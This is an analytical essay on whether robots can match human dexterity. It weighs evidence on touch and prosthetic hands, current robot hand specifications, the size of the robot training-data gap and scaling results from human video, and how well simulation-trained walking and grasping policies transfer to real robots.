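How badly people do with numbed fingers depends heavily on the task. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, volunteers lifted a 665-gram object with several numbed fingers and did not drop it. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) cites another experiment in which seven out of ten people dropped an object after losing feeling in their finger pads. A grip using several fingers is more stable than a pinch, which may explain part of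 the difference.

These experiments test people within hours of losing touch, before they have had much chance to adapt. Miall and colleagues studied three people who had lived for 15 to 40 years without touch or any sense of where their unseen limbs were. All three could pick up most of the 20 test objects by watching their hands, and they simplified the task by folding unused fingers away or holding them straight. Small objects remained difficult. To lift a pencil into a writing position, two people steadied it with the other hand, and the third tipped it up with a finger. On a questionnaire about 18 everyday activities, only two were easy for all three. The man had found a workaround for nearly everything and rated just two activities as difficult. The two women rated the eight hardest as difficult or impossible.

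Binder goes too far in saying that people with permanent numbness learn to handle things "perfectly well" by sight. Miall and colleagues mention another patient who needed about 14 minutes to fill a pegboard, ten times as long as healthy people. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes a man known as GO, who could trace shapes and tap his fingers while watching them but whose hands were "relatively useless to him in daily life". Robots have an advantage over these patients, who had lost the sense of position as well as touch, because a robot's encoders always measure the angles of its joints.

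Another reader reminded Brooks of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that makers of humanoids promise a machine that can do factory work and nursing as well as a person. For other purposes, a slow robot might be good enough. A robot that takes four times as long as a worker but runs around the clock would do three-quarters as much work as someone on an eight-hour shift. The longer hours wouldn't help with tasks it could not do at all, such as catching something as it slips.

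### Hooks, bionic hands and tools without hands

Binder's second reply is that people farm, weld and do construction work with split hooks. A split hook is a prosthetic hand with two rigid fingers, which the wearer opens by pulling a cable with the shoulder. If such a crude device is enough for this work, most of what makes a hand useful must come from the person controlling it.

The closest comparison of a hook with a robotic hand comes from a single user. Schweitzer, Thali and Egger (2018), in *Case-study of a user-driven prosthetic arm design*, report five years of use at work and two intensive weeks with each of two prostheses. The user, Wolf Schweitzer, is a forensic pathologist with one arm amputated below the elbow, whose job includes undressing and turning bodies that weigh 50 to 130 kilograms. A motorised five-fingered hand costing $80,000 gripped far too weakly for this work, dropped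 things when the arm changed position, and lost its control signal after ten minutes of sweating. Its protective glove could tear within ten minutes of light work. A cable-driven arm with interchangeable hooks and grippers did the same job, cost about $11,000, and needed repairs every 9 to 12 months.

A robot would avoid some of the motorised hand's failures because it has no sweaty skin between its controller and its motors, but it would still be affected by the weak grip and torn gloves. Schweitzer had also spent years developing the cable-driven arm, so he was not a neutral judge. *Functional assessment of current upper limb prostheses* (Capsi-Morales, Piazza and colleagues, 2023) offers a broader comparison, based on nearly eight hours of video of 23 people competing in Cybathlon, an international contest for users of assistive devices. Cable-driven devices were more reliable, while commercial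 motorised hands did well at dexterous grasping. The simplest device, a cable-driven gripper, won the arm race in 2016, but a multifunctional hand called HANDSON, described in *HANDSON Hand*, won in 2024.

The prosthesis evidence is weaker than Binder suggests. Binder describes hooks as having essentially no sense of touch, but Schweitzer and colleagues note that the cable lets the wearer feel how hard the hook is gripping. A hook therefore gives its wearer one good force signal, which a robot could get from a force sensor in its gripper. A more serious problem is that most of these wearers still have a natural hand, which they can use for the fiddly part of the job. They are also a selected group. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a survey in which three-quarters of employed amputees had moved to jobs that were less heavy but needed more intellectual ability. The survey doesn't show how much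 of this shift came from the limits of the devices.

Binder's remaining reply is that factory robots can do without hands. A robot doesn't need to hold a screwdriver if the factory bolts one to its arm. Automatic stations already detect a badly started screw from the torque, wrap tape at a set tension and splice wires with ultrasound. Workers mostly place the parts and feed the machine, which takes less skill. Lee, though much more pessimistic than Binder about timing, accepts a version of this. In his conversation with Cotra, he imagines cheap, reliable humanoids with "crappy hands" that could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. He thinks the quality, number and cost of robots can partly substitute for one another.

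Brooks and Binder disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brooks disputes the claim that a humanoid can step into any manual job without changes to the workplace. He expects plenty of specialized robots within fifteen years, many with wheels, simple grippers or suction cups. Binder asks whether machines could do the work after engineers have redesigned the workplace around them. Even if Brooks is entirely right about touch, Binder's factories could still run, although homes, old buildings and existing equipment would be harder to automate.

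### Robot hands compared with human hands

Sceptical comparisons often rely on old hardware. Inference Magazine compared human grip with that of NASA's Robonaut 2 hand, which could hold 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which could hold 4. Makers' figures for newer hands are much better. Sharpa's SharpaWave is about the size of a human hand and has 22 powered joints. RoboticsTomorrow's *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (2025) says that each fingertip contains a tiny camera and over 1,000 touch-sensing points, and can measure forces to within 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram. Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave* lists the hand's strength and price, heise online gives its intended lifetime, and Honda has published endurance results for its own hand.

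| | Human hand | Older robot hands | SharpaWave | Honda's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | About 20 kg for an average man, 50 kg or more for a strong one | 4 kg (Shadow), 9 kg (Robonaut 2) | 40 kg listed; over 20 N at a fingertip | 50 N at a fingertip for up to 150 seconds |
| Touch sensing | About 17,000 receptors, 1,000 of them at each fingertip | 17 and 94 sensors on two other hands | Over 1,000 points at each fingertip | 288 channels, plus a force sensor in each fingertip |
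| Lifetime | Decades, with self-repair | Not stated | Designed for over a million grips | Over 450,000 test cycles completed |

The strength figures measure different things. SharpaWave's 40 kilograms is probably a load hanging from curled fingers, while twenty newtons at a fingertip is only about the weight of two kilograms. Honda's 150-second limit probably reflects the heat small motors produce when they hold a load. Even so, these hands are no longer several times weaker than a person's, as older ones were.

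The best robot fingertips now have about as many sensing points as Brooks counts touch receptors in a human fingertip, though *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* gives a higher human figure of about 2,500 per square centimetre. But robot fingertips that sense touch with an internal camera miss fast vibrations. A camera cannot follow a vibration faster than half its frame rate, so at 60 frames a second it would miss anything above 30 cycles a second, whereas human fingertips can feel vibrations of several hundred. Faster cameras or separate vibration sensors would help. Most of the human hand's other touch receptors are spread over the rest of the fingers and the palm, where Honda's robot hand has some sensors, but far fewer than a person has receptors.

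The gap remains widest in how long the hands last. A hand that closes once every five seconds around the clock makes a million grips in 58 days. At SharpaWave's listed price of $50,000, a hand that lasted that long would cost about $36 per hour of work, excluding the rest of the robot. Honda's hand had reached 450,000 cycles in testing, equal to 26 days at the same pace, and may last longer. Dirt and collisions at work could shorten either hand's life. Prices may fall quickly. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* mentions a $600 hand, which would be affordable to replace often if it lasted even a few weeks.

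Adding joints to a robot hand is easier than using them. NEO's hands had 22 degrees of freedom when 1X launched it in 2025. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* describes a redesign with 25, which 1X says can do virtually any task a human hand can. Such claims are hard to test until a human pilot or a policy can control those joints individually.

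### Work that remains doubtful

Even Binder is unsure about handling floppy materials, applying force in awkward places and working by feel. People still assemble most wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and machinery, by hand. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and splice the wires, but none lays out a whole harness, and laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps. The reasons are partly economic, since nearly every harness is different and cheap labour has undercut fixed machinery. Binder thinks an AGI would understand how a cable moves about as well as people do, and that better sensors could supply the reflex of closing the fingers on contact, but nobody has yet shown that these would be enough.

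Exerting force in cramped places looks more like an ordinary engineering problem. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as someone standing unsupported, and Brooks notes that manual work often involves elbows, legs and the front of the body. A robot could clamp itself to the structure or to a heavy cart, but it would still have to fit into the space and find something strong enough to clamp onto.

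The hardest of these cases is work done by feel, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange or turning a fastener inside a cabinet. Brooks's example is reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, recognising the objects there and pulling out the right one. The numbed-finger experiments don't show that such work is possible without touch, because the volunteers could see what they were doing. GO lost control of even simple finger movements after about 30 seconds without sight. A robot could still measure the position of its fingers, and it might carry a small camera and a light into the gap. Designers could also avoid the task in new equipment by using modules that slide onto guide pins, which a robot could swap whole, but this wouldn't help with older equipment.

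Tests with today's piloted robots can't show whether the newest hands are good enough for this work. A fingertip with 1,000 sensing points may detect the click of a hidden connector, but a pilot watching through a headset won't feel it. A fair test would need an interface that lets the pilot feel what the fingertip senses, or a policy that has learned to use the sensors.

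## Training on real-world data: the size of the gap

A robot hand is of little use without a trained controller, and controllers learn mostly from recordings of physical tasks. The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of held about one year of data, which many operators and robots had collected in under a year. At that pace, robots would take 100,000 years to accumulate as much training data as ChatGPT.

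Goldberg doesn't print the calculation, but it is easy to rebuild from text alone. Suppose someone reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. That comes to 320 tokens a minute, or 168 million a year, so

reading time in years ≈ tokens / 168 million

Seventeen trillion tokens would therefore take about 100,000 years to read, and that token count is consistent with the tens of trillions that Potter gives for the largest models. The size of the gap depends heavily on which model robots are supposed to match. GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT, learned from about 300 billion tokens, or 1,800 years of reading. If an hour of handling objects were equivalent to an hour of reading, a robotic GPT-3 would need less than a fiftieth of Goldberg's figure.

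### What a fleet could collect

The 100,000-year figure also depends on collection never speeding up. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that eight hours of piloting produce only eight hours of data. But many pilots can work at once. A year has 8,766 hours, so the gap is about 877 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 73 million hours a year and close the gap in about 12 years. With 100,000 robots, it would take about 1.2 years.

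Human pilots would make this expensive. If each works 2,000 hours a year, the smaller fleet needs 36,500 pilots, and at $20 an hour the full 877 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion in wages. The largest technology companies could afford that. An AGI that could pilot robots would save the wages, and the number of robots would then limit how quickly data could be collected. A production delay would therefore lengthen the design delay, because developers would have to wait for robots to collect training data.

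Data collection has sped up a great deal since Goldberg wrote. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours within a year. By November 2025 the startup Generalist had 270,000 hours, or 31 continuous years, and was adding over 10,000 a week. Its announcement, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, says robotics is "no longer limited by data". But at 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total, so the claim is true only if robots need far less data than language models do.

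### Why hours are a poor measure

Robots may well need less data than language models. A language model has to learn dozens of languages and many facts that a robot doesn't need, and most robot controllers start from a model already trained to recognise objects and interpret instructions. Goldberg expects robots to need much more data, because physical work is more complex than text. There is little evidence for either view yet, and comparing hours of recording can't settle the question because one hour can differ so much from another.

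The variety of training data matters more than the hours recorded. Factories already run thousands of robots around the clock, but Goldberg notes that companies save little of the data, partly because a robot that makes the same weld all day produces almost no new information. Generalist compared models trained on eight datasets and found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also treats diversity as something developers can increase separately from hours, with its own effect on robot performance.

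Many recorded hours are also useless for training. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated recordings are used, because piloting is so clumsy. But discarding every failure leaves a robot with no examples of how to recover from a slip. Most recordings also omit touch, which Brooks considers essential to dexterity. If he is right, no amount of recordings without touch would be enough.

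### How performance grows with data

A better approach is to train the same model on different amounts of data and see how much it improves. Few researchers did this before 2025. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, went through 327 papers and found that 13% included any test of this kind, whether of data, model size or computing power. They fitted a power law to each test. For data, its basic form is

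*L*(*D*) = (*A*/*D*)^α

where *L* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, *A* is a constant and α measures how quickly the error falls. Earlier researchers had found an α of 0.076 for language models, which means that ten times as much data reduces the error by 16%. If α were 0.5, it would reduce the error by 68%.

Sartor and Thompson concluded that robots improve notably faster with scale than language models. The comparison is loose because their figure measures success at physical tasks, while the language figure measures errors in predicting text. Many of the tests also had very few data points. Only 147 of the 275 tests on data had three or more, and the fitted curve has three constants, so it can pass through almost any three points. They also describe a more useful early result from an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which performance improved quickly with the number of different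 objects and environments (α between 0.45 and 0.84), while the number of demonstrations mattered less.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are much larger, and most of them use recordings of people. Generalist's recordings come from cheap devices that people wear or hold while they work. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *Motus2* (2026) used video from head-mounted cameras, as did the company Dyna Robotics for its DYNA-2 model, the subject of topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. In each case the developers trained a model on the human recordings, added a much smaller amount of robot data, and tested it on robots.

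| Model | Human recordings | Robot tasks | Result as recordings increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | None, then 270,000 hours | Servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes, packing phones | Average success rose from 19% to 64% |
| EgoScale | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Five tasks with 22-joint hands, including unscrewing caps and using a syringe | Average score, with credit for partial completion, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
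| Motus2 | None, then first-person film | Five dexterous tasks, including screwing in a bulb | Average success rose from 0% to 51% |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1 million hours | 14 tasks | Overall score rose from 20% to 53% |

Generalist reports that its next model, GEN-1, released in April 2026 and trained on over 500,000 hours, succeeded 99% of the time on the same three tasks after about an hour of robot data for each. But Generalist had also changed the training methods, the computing power and the way the model runs, so only the rise from 19% to 64% isolates the effect of the human recordings.

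These results partly answer Goldberg's objection that video doesn't show a hand's detailed motion. Zheng and colleagues used software to estimate the camera's movement and the position of 21 points on each hand, then converted these into joint angles for the SharpaWave hand. The estimates were noisy, but the robots kept improving as the researchers added more video. When they trained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon, so even rough finger positions evidently helped.

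The same experiment gives an idea of how far such gains could continue. Zheng and colleagues found that the error in predicting human hand movements fell along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the data:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(*D*)

The paper defines *D* as hours of film, but the formula then gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. *D* presumably stands for thousands of hours. Even so, the line would reach zero at a few million hours, so it has to flatten before then. Dyna Robotics is aiming for ten million hours, which should be enough to find out where it flattens.

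DYNA-2's scores show how much data it takes to improve a model through volume alone. With 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video, the model scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, an average gain of 11 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate continued, Goldberg's 877 million hours would bring the score to about 85%. Individual tasks can improve much more abruptly. Robots running DYNA-2 never turned a lockbox key when the model had trained on 100,000 hours or less, but succeeded 90% of the time when it had trained on a million. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, found no levelling off either, over a narrower range of roughly 5,300 to 53,000 hours.

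Physical Intelligence has relied more on teleoperation. According to *LDA-1B* (2026), its π0.5 model learned from more than 10,000 hours of it. In the *Motus2* tests, π0.5 failed every attempt at all five tasks, even though it had the same final training on the target robot as the other models. A model that started from ordinary video generation also failed every attempt. Adding first-person film raised the average success rate to 51%, and a further stage of robot data raised it to 84%. Physical Intelligence's own robots mostly have simple grippers, so π0.5 may have failed partly because the hands were unfamiliar. *HumanScale* (2026) compared the two sources more directly, at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 hours, and found that film of people could beat robot recordings of the same length. However, it measured error in predicting a robot's movements rather than success at a task.

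The amount of data a robot needs also depends on how exact the work is. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested three tasks, including inserting a peg, and found that

log *N* = *a* + *b* / (*P* − *c*)

where *N* is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, *P* is the permitted error in position, *c* is a limit specific to the task, and *a* and *b* are constants. The data required rises explosively as the tolerance approaches the limit. If working to within two millimetres of the limit takes ten times as much data as very loose work, working to within one millimetre takes a hundred times as much. A robot that learned fine assembly only by copying positions could therefore need an impractical amount of data. People avoid much of this by letting the peg slide until it drops into the hole, and a robot with a yielding arm and a force sensor could do the same.

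### Computing power is not the limit

Robot developers could train much larger models if they had enough data. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest manipulation models used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models in other fields. That figure includes the earlier training of any language or vision model built into a manipulation model. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 used the most compute for robotics training itself, about 10²³ operations. Grok 4, the largest model in the comparison, used 5,000 times as much.

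Many of the best manipulation models come from companies that also build much larger language models. Epoch AI infers that these companies had the computing power to train larger manipulation models but couldn't use it effectively, probably because data was scarce and perhaps because of the hardware. Generalist's experiments fit this explanation. Its models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from extra data early on, while those with 7 billion continued to improve. This suggests that a larger model is worth training only when there is enough data to make use of its size.

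If data is the limit, progress after AGI could be sudden. A new source of data, or a method that needed less of it, would let developers immediately start much larger training runs on existing chips. Better controllers might then arrive within months, unless developers were already using the chips for other AGI work.

### More data or more engineering

Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that it will happen soon. He accepts the AI researcher Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods fed with data have overtaken the best hand-designed ones. In the UC Berkeley News interview, republished by The Robot Report, he said that humanoids would not be working as surgeons or butlers within two, five or even ten years. One of his examples, in September 2025, was that no robot could change a light bulb, but by August 2026 the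 *Motus2* robot was screwing one in on 18 of 20 attempts, after training for that task.

For the next few years, Goldberg recommends what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide the job into modules based on geometry and physics, such as planning a path for the arm, test each one separately, and use learning where it helps. A robot built this way can be reliable enough to sell, and its daily work supplies data to improve it and teach it related skills. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel. His examples are Waymo's taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of data, which helped Ambi develop a machine that stacks parcels.

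Twenty-two years is about 193,000 hours, not far short of Generalist's collection in 2025. But nearly all of it shows parcels, and none of it would teach a robot to fasten a button or route a cable. The flywheel mainly produces data on work that robots can already do. Goldberg's plan is to expand step by step into neighbouring skills, but nobody knows how many steps it would take to get from handling parcels to plumbing.

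Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes the underlying chicken-and-egg problem. People won't buy a robot until it is useful, and it can't become useful without data from people using it. Self-driving cars avoided this problem because drivers bought and drove them anyway. Dream Labs hopes robots can avoid it too, through cheap hardware (a two-armed setup can now cost $2,000) and a model that can control two-armed robots it never encountered in training.

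Others doubt that abundant video can replace scarce robot data. Li argues in *Robotics has a scaling law* that video teaches robots to see but not to grip. LAPA, a model trained only on raw video, coped better with unfamiliar objects than a model trained on robot actions, but it fumbled the grasp more often. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about a million hours of web video and then needed only 62 hours of robot data to pick up and put down unfamiliar objects 65 to 80% of the time, though these are fairly easy movements. The EgoScale results suggest that video can also teach finger movements if someone extracts them first, but video doesn't record how hard the fingers press.

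### If AGI learned as efficiently as people

All of these estimates assume that robots will keep learning the way they do now. People learn from far less data. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, or 13 continuous years, including the time when their hands were idle. A fleet of 10,000 robots could record that much in less than a day. If an AGI could learn movement as efficiently as a person, the 100,000-year gap would hardly matter.

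There is some reason to expect AGI to learn new tasks from a few examples. People in remote jobs constantly have to learn unfamiliar tools and procedures this way, so a system that could do all those jobs would need either the same ability or prior training broad enough to make such learning unnecessary. Only the ability to learn from a few examples would help much with robots, and even that might not extend to movement. Learning accounting software from a manual may have little in common with learning to feel when a screw is cross-threaded. People also start with what evolution has given them, as Moravec stressed.

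Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, is the best evidence that quick learning can extend to movement. Researchers gave the model a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, which it kept in its short-term memory while controlling the robot. Without further training, it succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening zips and taking money from a wallet. Five minutes of demonstrations and very brief training raised that to 83%. Generalist had not trained the model to learn from single examples, but the ability appeared as general training went on, much as it had in GPT-3, which averaged about 45% on language tasks after one example.

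The tasks were short and simple, and skills learned from one demonstration were more brittle than trained ones. Learning this quickly also depended on a great deal of earlier experience. The brief training changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which Generalist interprets as adjusting knowledge the model already had. Zheng and colleagues found the same dependence. After one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, their robot folded shirts with 88% success and unscrewed bottles with 55%, but it failed when they left out either the 20,000 hours of film or a smaller set of matched human and robot recordings.

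That earlier experience is comparable in scale to a person's. Generalist's half a million hours are a little over four times the waking life of the 20-year-old, although they are largely manual work. Robots still learn much less from each hour than people do, so the learning method could be much better.

Efficient learning would help least with jobs like plugging in the hidden connector. A video of the job shows a hand going behind a panel and coming out again, and even a learner that needs only one example needs that example to include what the fingers felt.

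## Training in simulation: why walking transfers better than handling

A simulator records the contact forces that video leaves out, and it can generate thousands of hours of practice without a robot or a human operator. Legged robots now routinely learn to walk in simulation and then walk on real floors without further training. Policies for handling objects can also transfer to real robots, but much less predictably, with success rates ranging from almost zero to nearly 100%.

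### From the simulator to the robot

Recent methods for teaching a humanoid to walk follow much the same steps:

1. Engineers load a model of the robot into a physics engine, a program that calculates how the body moves from one instant to the next, given the motor torques, gravity and contact forces.
2. The engine runs thousands of copies at once. *Walk the PLANC* (2026), which trained Unitree's G1 humanoid to cross stepping stones, used 4,096, so each simulated second added more than an hour of practice.
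3. Fifty times a second, the policy sets target angles for the joints of each copy, and reinforcement learning improves it from the results.
4. The program gives each copy slightly different physics. In *Walk the PLANC*, friction coefficients ranged from 0.4 to 1.0, and the robot's mass and balance point also varied. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) added variation in the motors' response and in the delay before a command took effect. In its toughest setting, something shoved the robot every one to three seconds.
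5. Training becomes harder in stages. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gradually raised the minimum delay from two time steps to five. In *Walk the PLANC*, a policy that started directly on the stepping stones learned only to stand still.
6. Engineers copy the finished network to the real robot and run it without further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

Varying the physics is known as *domain randomization*. Ordinary training would look for the policy that earns the most reward in one simulated world. Randomization looks for the policy π with the highest average reward across many:

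*J*(π) = average of *R*(π, ξ), with ξ drawn from *P*

Here ξ is one set of values for friction, mass, delay and so on, *P* is the range of values the engineers chose, and *R* is the reward. No copy has to match the real robot exactly. If the real robot's values fall within the range, it should behave much like one more copy.

Randomizing over a wide range tends to make a policy cautious, because it must cope with every value in that range. Randomization also can't make up for physics that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator treats a cable as a stiff rod, varying the rod's weight won't prepare a policy for a cable that bends.

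### Why this works for walking

A robot's body stays much the same from day to day, and its maker knows the size and weight of each part. On ordinary ground it touches the world mainly through its feet, and the exact friction under a foot matters little as long as the foot doesn't slip. A foot holds its position while

*F*t ≤ μ*F*n

where *F*t is the sideways force on the foot, *F*n is the force pressing it down, and μ is the friction coefficient. Below that limit the floor supplies whatever sideways force is needed, so the robot moves in the same way whether μ is 0.6 or 0.9.

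Feedback corrects many of the remaining errors. The robot measures its own tilt and joint angles directly, and if one foot lands two centimetres off target, the next step can compensate. On ordinary floors it can walk without a camera, so it doesn't matter that simulated images look different from real ones.

Walking still has a sim-to-real gap. *AGILE* (2026) reports that its main failures came from real motors and contacts behaving differently from simulated ones, and from policies that demanded movements too violent for the motors. Randomization and limits on abrupt movement solved both problems, and all five humanoid tasks, which included standing up and dancing, worked on real robots. However, the transfer was judged by watching the robots, without motion capture. The stepping-stone success rates in *Walk the PLANC*, which reach 100% on difficult flat courses, come from simulation.

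Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, adapted a general robot model using only simulated examples, then tested it on a real G1 robot. The robot had to walk to a table, pick up a banana and put it in a basket. It completed the walk in all 20 trials, the pick in 15 and the whole task in 12. An existing controller kept the robot balanced, so the new policy only had to steer it, but the same policy and controller also produced the failed grasps.

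### Why handling is harder

The shape and weight of a robot's own body are known in advance, but the robot has to estimate the shape, weight and position of each new object, usually from camera images. Contacts also start and stop many times a second as the fingers roll and slide, and each start or stop changes the forces abruptly.

Friction matters more here too. To lift an object of mass *m* between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

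*N* = *mg* / 2μ

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 300-gram object, that is 3.7 newtons if μ is 0.4 but only 1.5 newtons if μ is 1.0. A policy that always allows for the slippery case will hold any mug, but it may crush a paper cup. The caution that costs a walking robot a little speed can ruin a delicate task.

Four projects from 2026 show how much the results vary. *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mostly simple tasks, such as sorting fruit. *DexSim2Real* (2026) measured the sim-to-real gap with ordinary randomization before trying to reduce it. *DEXTERA* (2026) reconstructed scenes from single images, and *MolmoB0T* (2026) used simulated training on a very large scale.

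| Experiment | Task | In simulation | On a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Eight tasks (average score) | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| *DexSim2Real*, ordinary randomization | Picking and placing | 93% | 72% |
| *DexSim2Real*, ordinary randomization | Stacking | 89% | 58% |
| *MolmoB0T* | Pulling open a door | 78% | 2 of 9 attempts |
| *DEXTERA* | Closing a laptop | 96% | 30% |

The gap in the first row is negligible, but Yin and colleagues started with π0.5, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of real robot data. They also found that simulated data was generally less useful than the same amount of real data. On the four tasks where they varied the amount, 500 real examples gave better results than 500 simulated ones, while 1,500 simulated examples gave better results than either. Policies did poorly on harder tasks even within the simulator, where none of the four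 models they compared scored above 0.30 at stacking bowls or blocks, and all scored close to zero at clearing a desktop.

*MolmoB0T* is stronger evidence, because its policies were trained without real robot data. The developers wrote planners that produced 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, with varied lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. On a real arm, the resulting policy picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 79% of 120 trials across four settings. A version of π0.5 trained on real robot data succeeded in 39%. The policies did much worse at opening doors, although hardware faults contributed. In *AffordSim* (2026), by contrast, the best simulation-trained policy averaged 25% success on a real arm and hung a mug on a rack in one of ten attempts.

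A surprising amount of the gap between simulation and reality is visual. *FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid entirely in simulation to walk to an object and grasp it, and the robot succeeded 73% of the time in unfamiliar real scenes. When the developers substituted a different image-processing network but kept the physics the same, success fell from 67% to 42% in simulation and to zero on the real robot. Yang and colleagues trained a policy on a mixture of real and simulated banana-picking, and it succeeded in six of ten real attempts. When they replaced the simulated images with real ones but kept the simulated movements, it succeeded in all ten.

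For tasks like these, simulated movement is already good enough, and better images would remove much of the gap. But picking up a banana tolerates a lot of error. Researchers tend to choose tasks their simulators can represent, and *MolmoB0T* uses only rigid and jointed objects for that reason. The published success rates are therefore little evidence of how well robots would handle cables, cloth or tight connectors, where errors in the simulated physics should matter most.

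Dexterous hands have made some progress too. Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*, trained a 22-joint hand in simulation on random objects, each made of a simple handle and head. They then tested it in 120 trials with 12 real tools it had never handled, including hammers, brushes and screwdrivers. The hand could pick a tool up from a table, turn it in its fingers and follow a movement taken from a video of a person. It did worse with thin tools and heavy ones. Of the failures, 44% happened because the camera system lost track of the tool and 35% because the hand dropped it. The researchers measured how much of the movement the tool followed to within two centimetres, so a hammer could score well without driving in a nail.

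### Simulators that learn from video

Another approach is to learn the simulator. A robot *world model* is a neural network that takes the current camera images and a planned action, then predicts the video that would follow. A policy can choose its next action from the predicted images and repeat the process without touching a real object. Nobody has to write equations for how a towel folds, and *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) identifies soft materials as a case where these models might outperform conventional simulators.

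Their typical mistake occurs at contact. The gripper closes just beside a cup, and the cup rises anyway. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this an interaction hallucination. It happens partly because people mostly record successful demonstrations, so the training data contain few missed grasps.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common such errors are. They altered recorded robot movements so that some would fail, had several models predict the results, and asked three people to look for impossible interactions in the predicted videos. Two older models produced them in 48% and 54% of videos, and the best earlier model in 7.5%. The rate for their own model fell from 48% to 6% after further training that penalised visible errors.

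That is a large improvement, but the reviewers could only judge whether a prediction looked possible, because there was no real video of the altered movements to compare it with. A video of a cup slipping out of the gripper would pass even if a real cup would have stayed put.

Wang and colleagues compared predictions with real outcomes, using three policies on four tasks. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.95, but the model was too optimistic about weak policies. The fitted line was

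predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

in percentage points, so a policy that always failed in reality would appear to succeed about one time in ten. Before the researchers added examples of failure to the training data, the figure was 18 points. Those examples came from a conventional physics simulator, so the learned model still depended partly on hand-written physics for its knowledge of failed contact.

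Simulators are already useful for choosing between policies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies inside a world model, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those from a large real-world comparison. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a conventional simulator ranked five policies in the same order as tests on the real robot did, although every policy scored higher in simulation.

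Training policies in simulation requires more accuracy than ranking them does. An error that raises every policy's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but reinforcement learning will exploit it. If the simulator counts near misses as successful grasps, training won't correct them. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that small errors in contact-heavy work quickly grow into hallucinations and make such training unstable. Jeon and colleagues name keeping objects consistent during sustained contact as a main remaining challenge. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) says that current benchmarks don't adequately test contact, force and deformation.

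### Could AGI build a much better simulator?

The Substack writer ameliakmichael argues that a sufficiently capable general-purpose model might work out the missing dynamics and build simulators realistic enough that policies trained in them need no real data. A robotics company could then start training in these simulators as soon as the model came out, and forecasts that extrapolate from the growth of real robot data would be far too slow. But ameliakmichael also thinks it's quite possible that nothing can substitute for real data, and notes that coding agents have not yet sped up robotics dramatically.

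AI systems can already do parts of this work. In Yang and colleagues' project, an AI agent turned smartphone images of a room and seven objects into a working simulation in about seven hours, for $23. It chose each object's mass and friction, then checked them by opening a virtual cabinet and dropping virtual objects. These checks could reveal a jammed door, but would miss a plausible but wrong friction value. *SimFoundry* (2026) also builds scenes automatically, and policies trained on its data put a pot on a real stove 99% of the time. Adding varied versions of the objects raised success with unfamiliar pots by 50 percentage points.

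*DexSim2Real* used an AI model to choose how to randomize the simulator. The gap between simulation and reality shrank from 22 points to 4.5 for picking and placing, and from 30 to about 7 for stacking. The improved system also combined several kinds of sensor, so better randomization may not explain all of the improvement.

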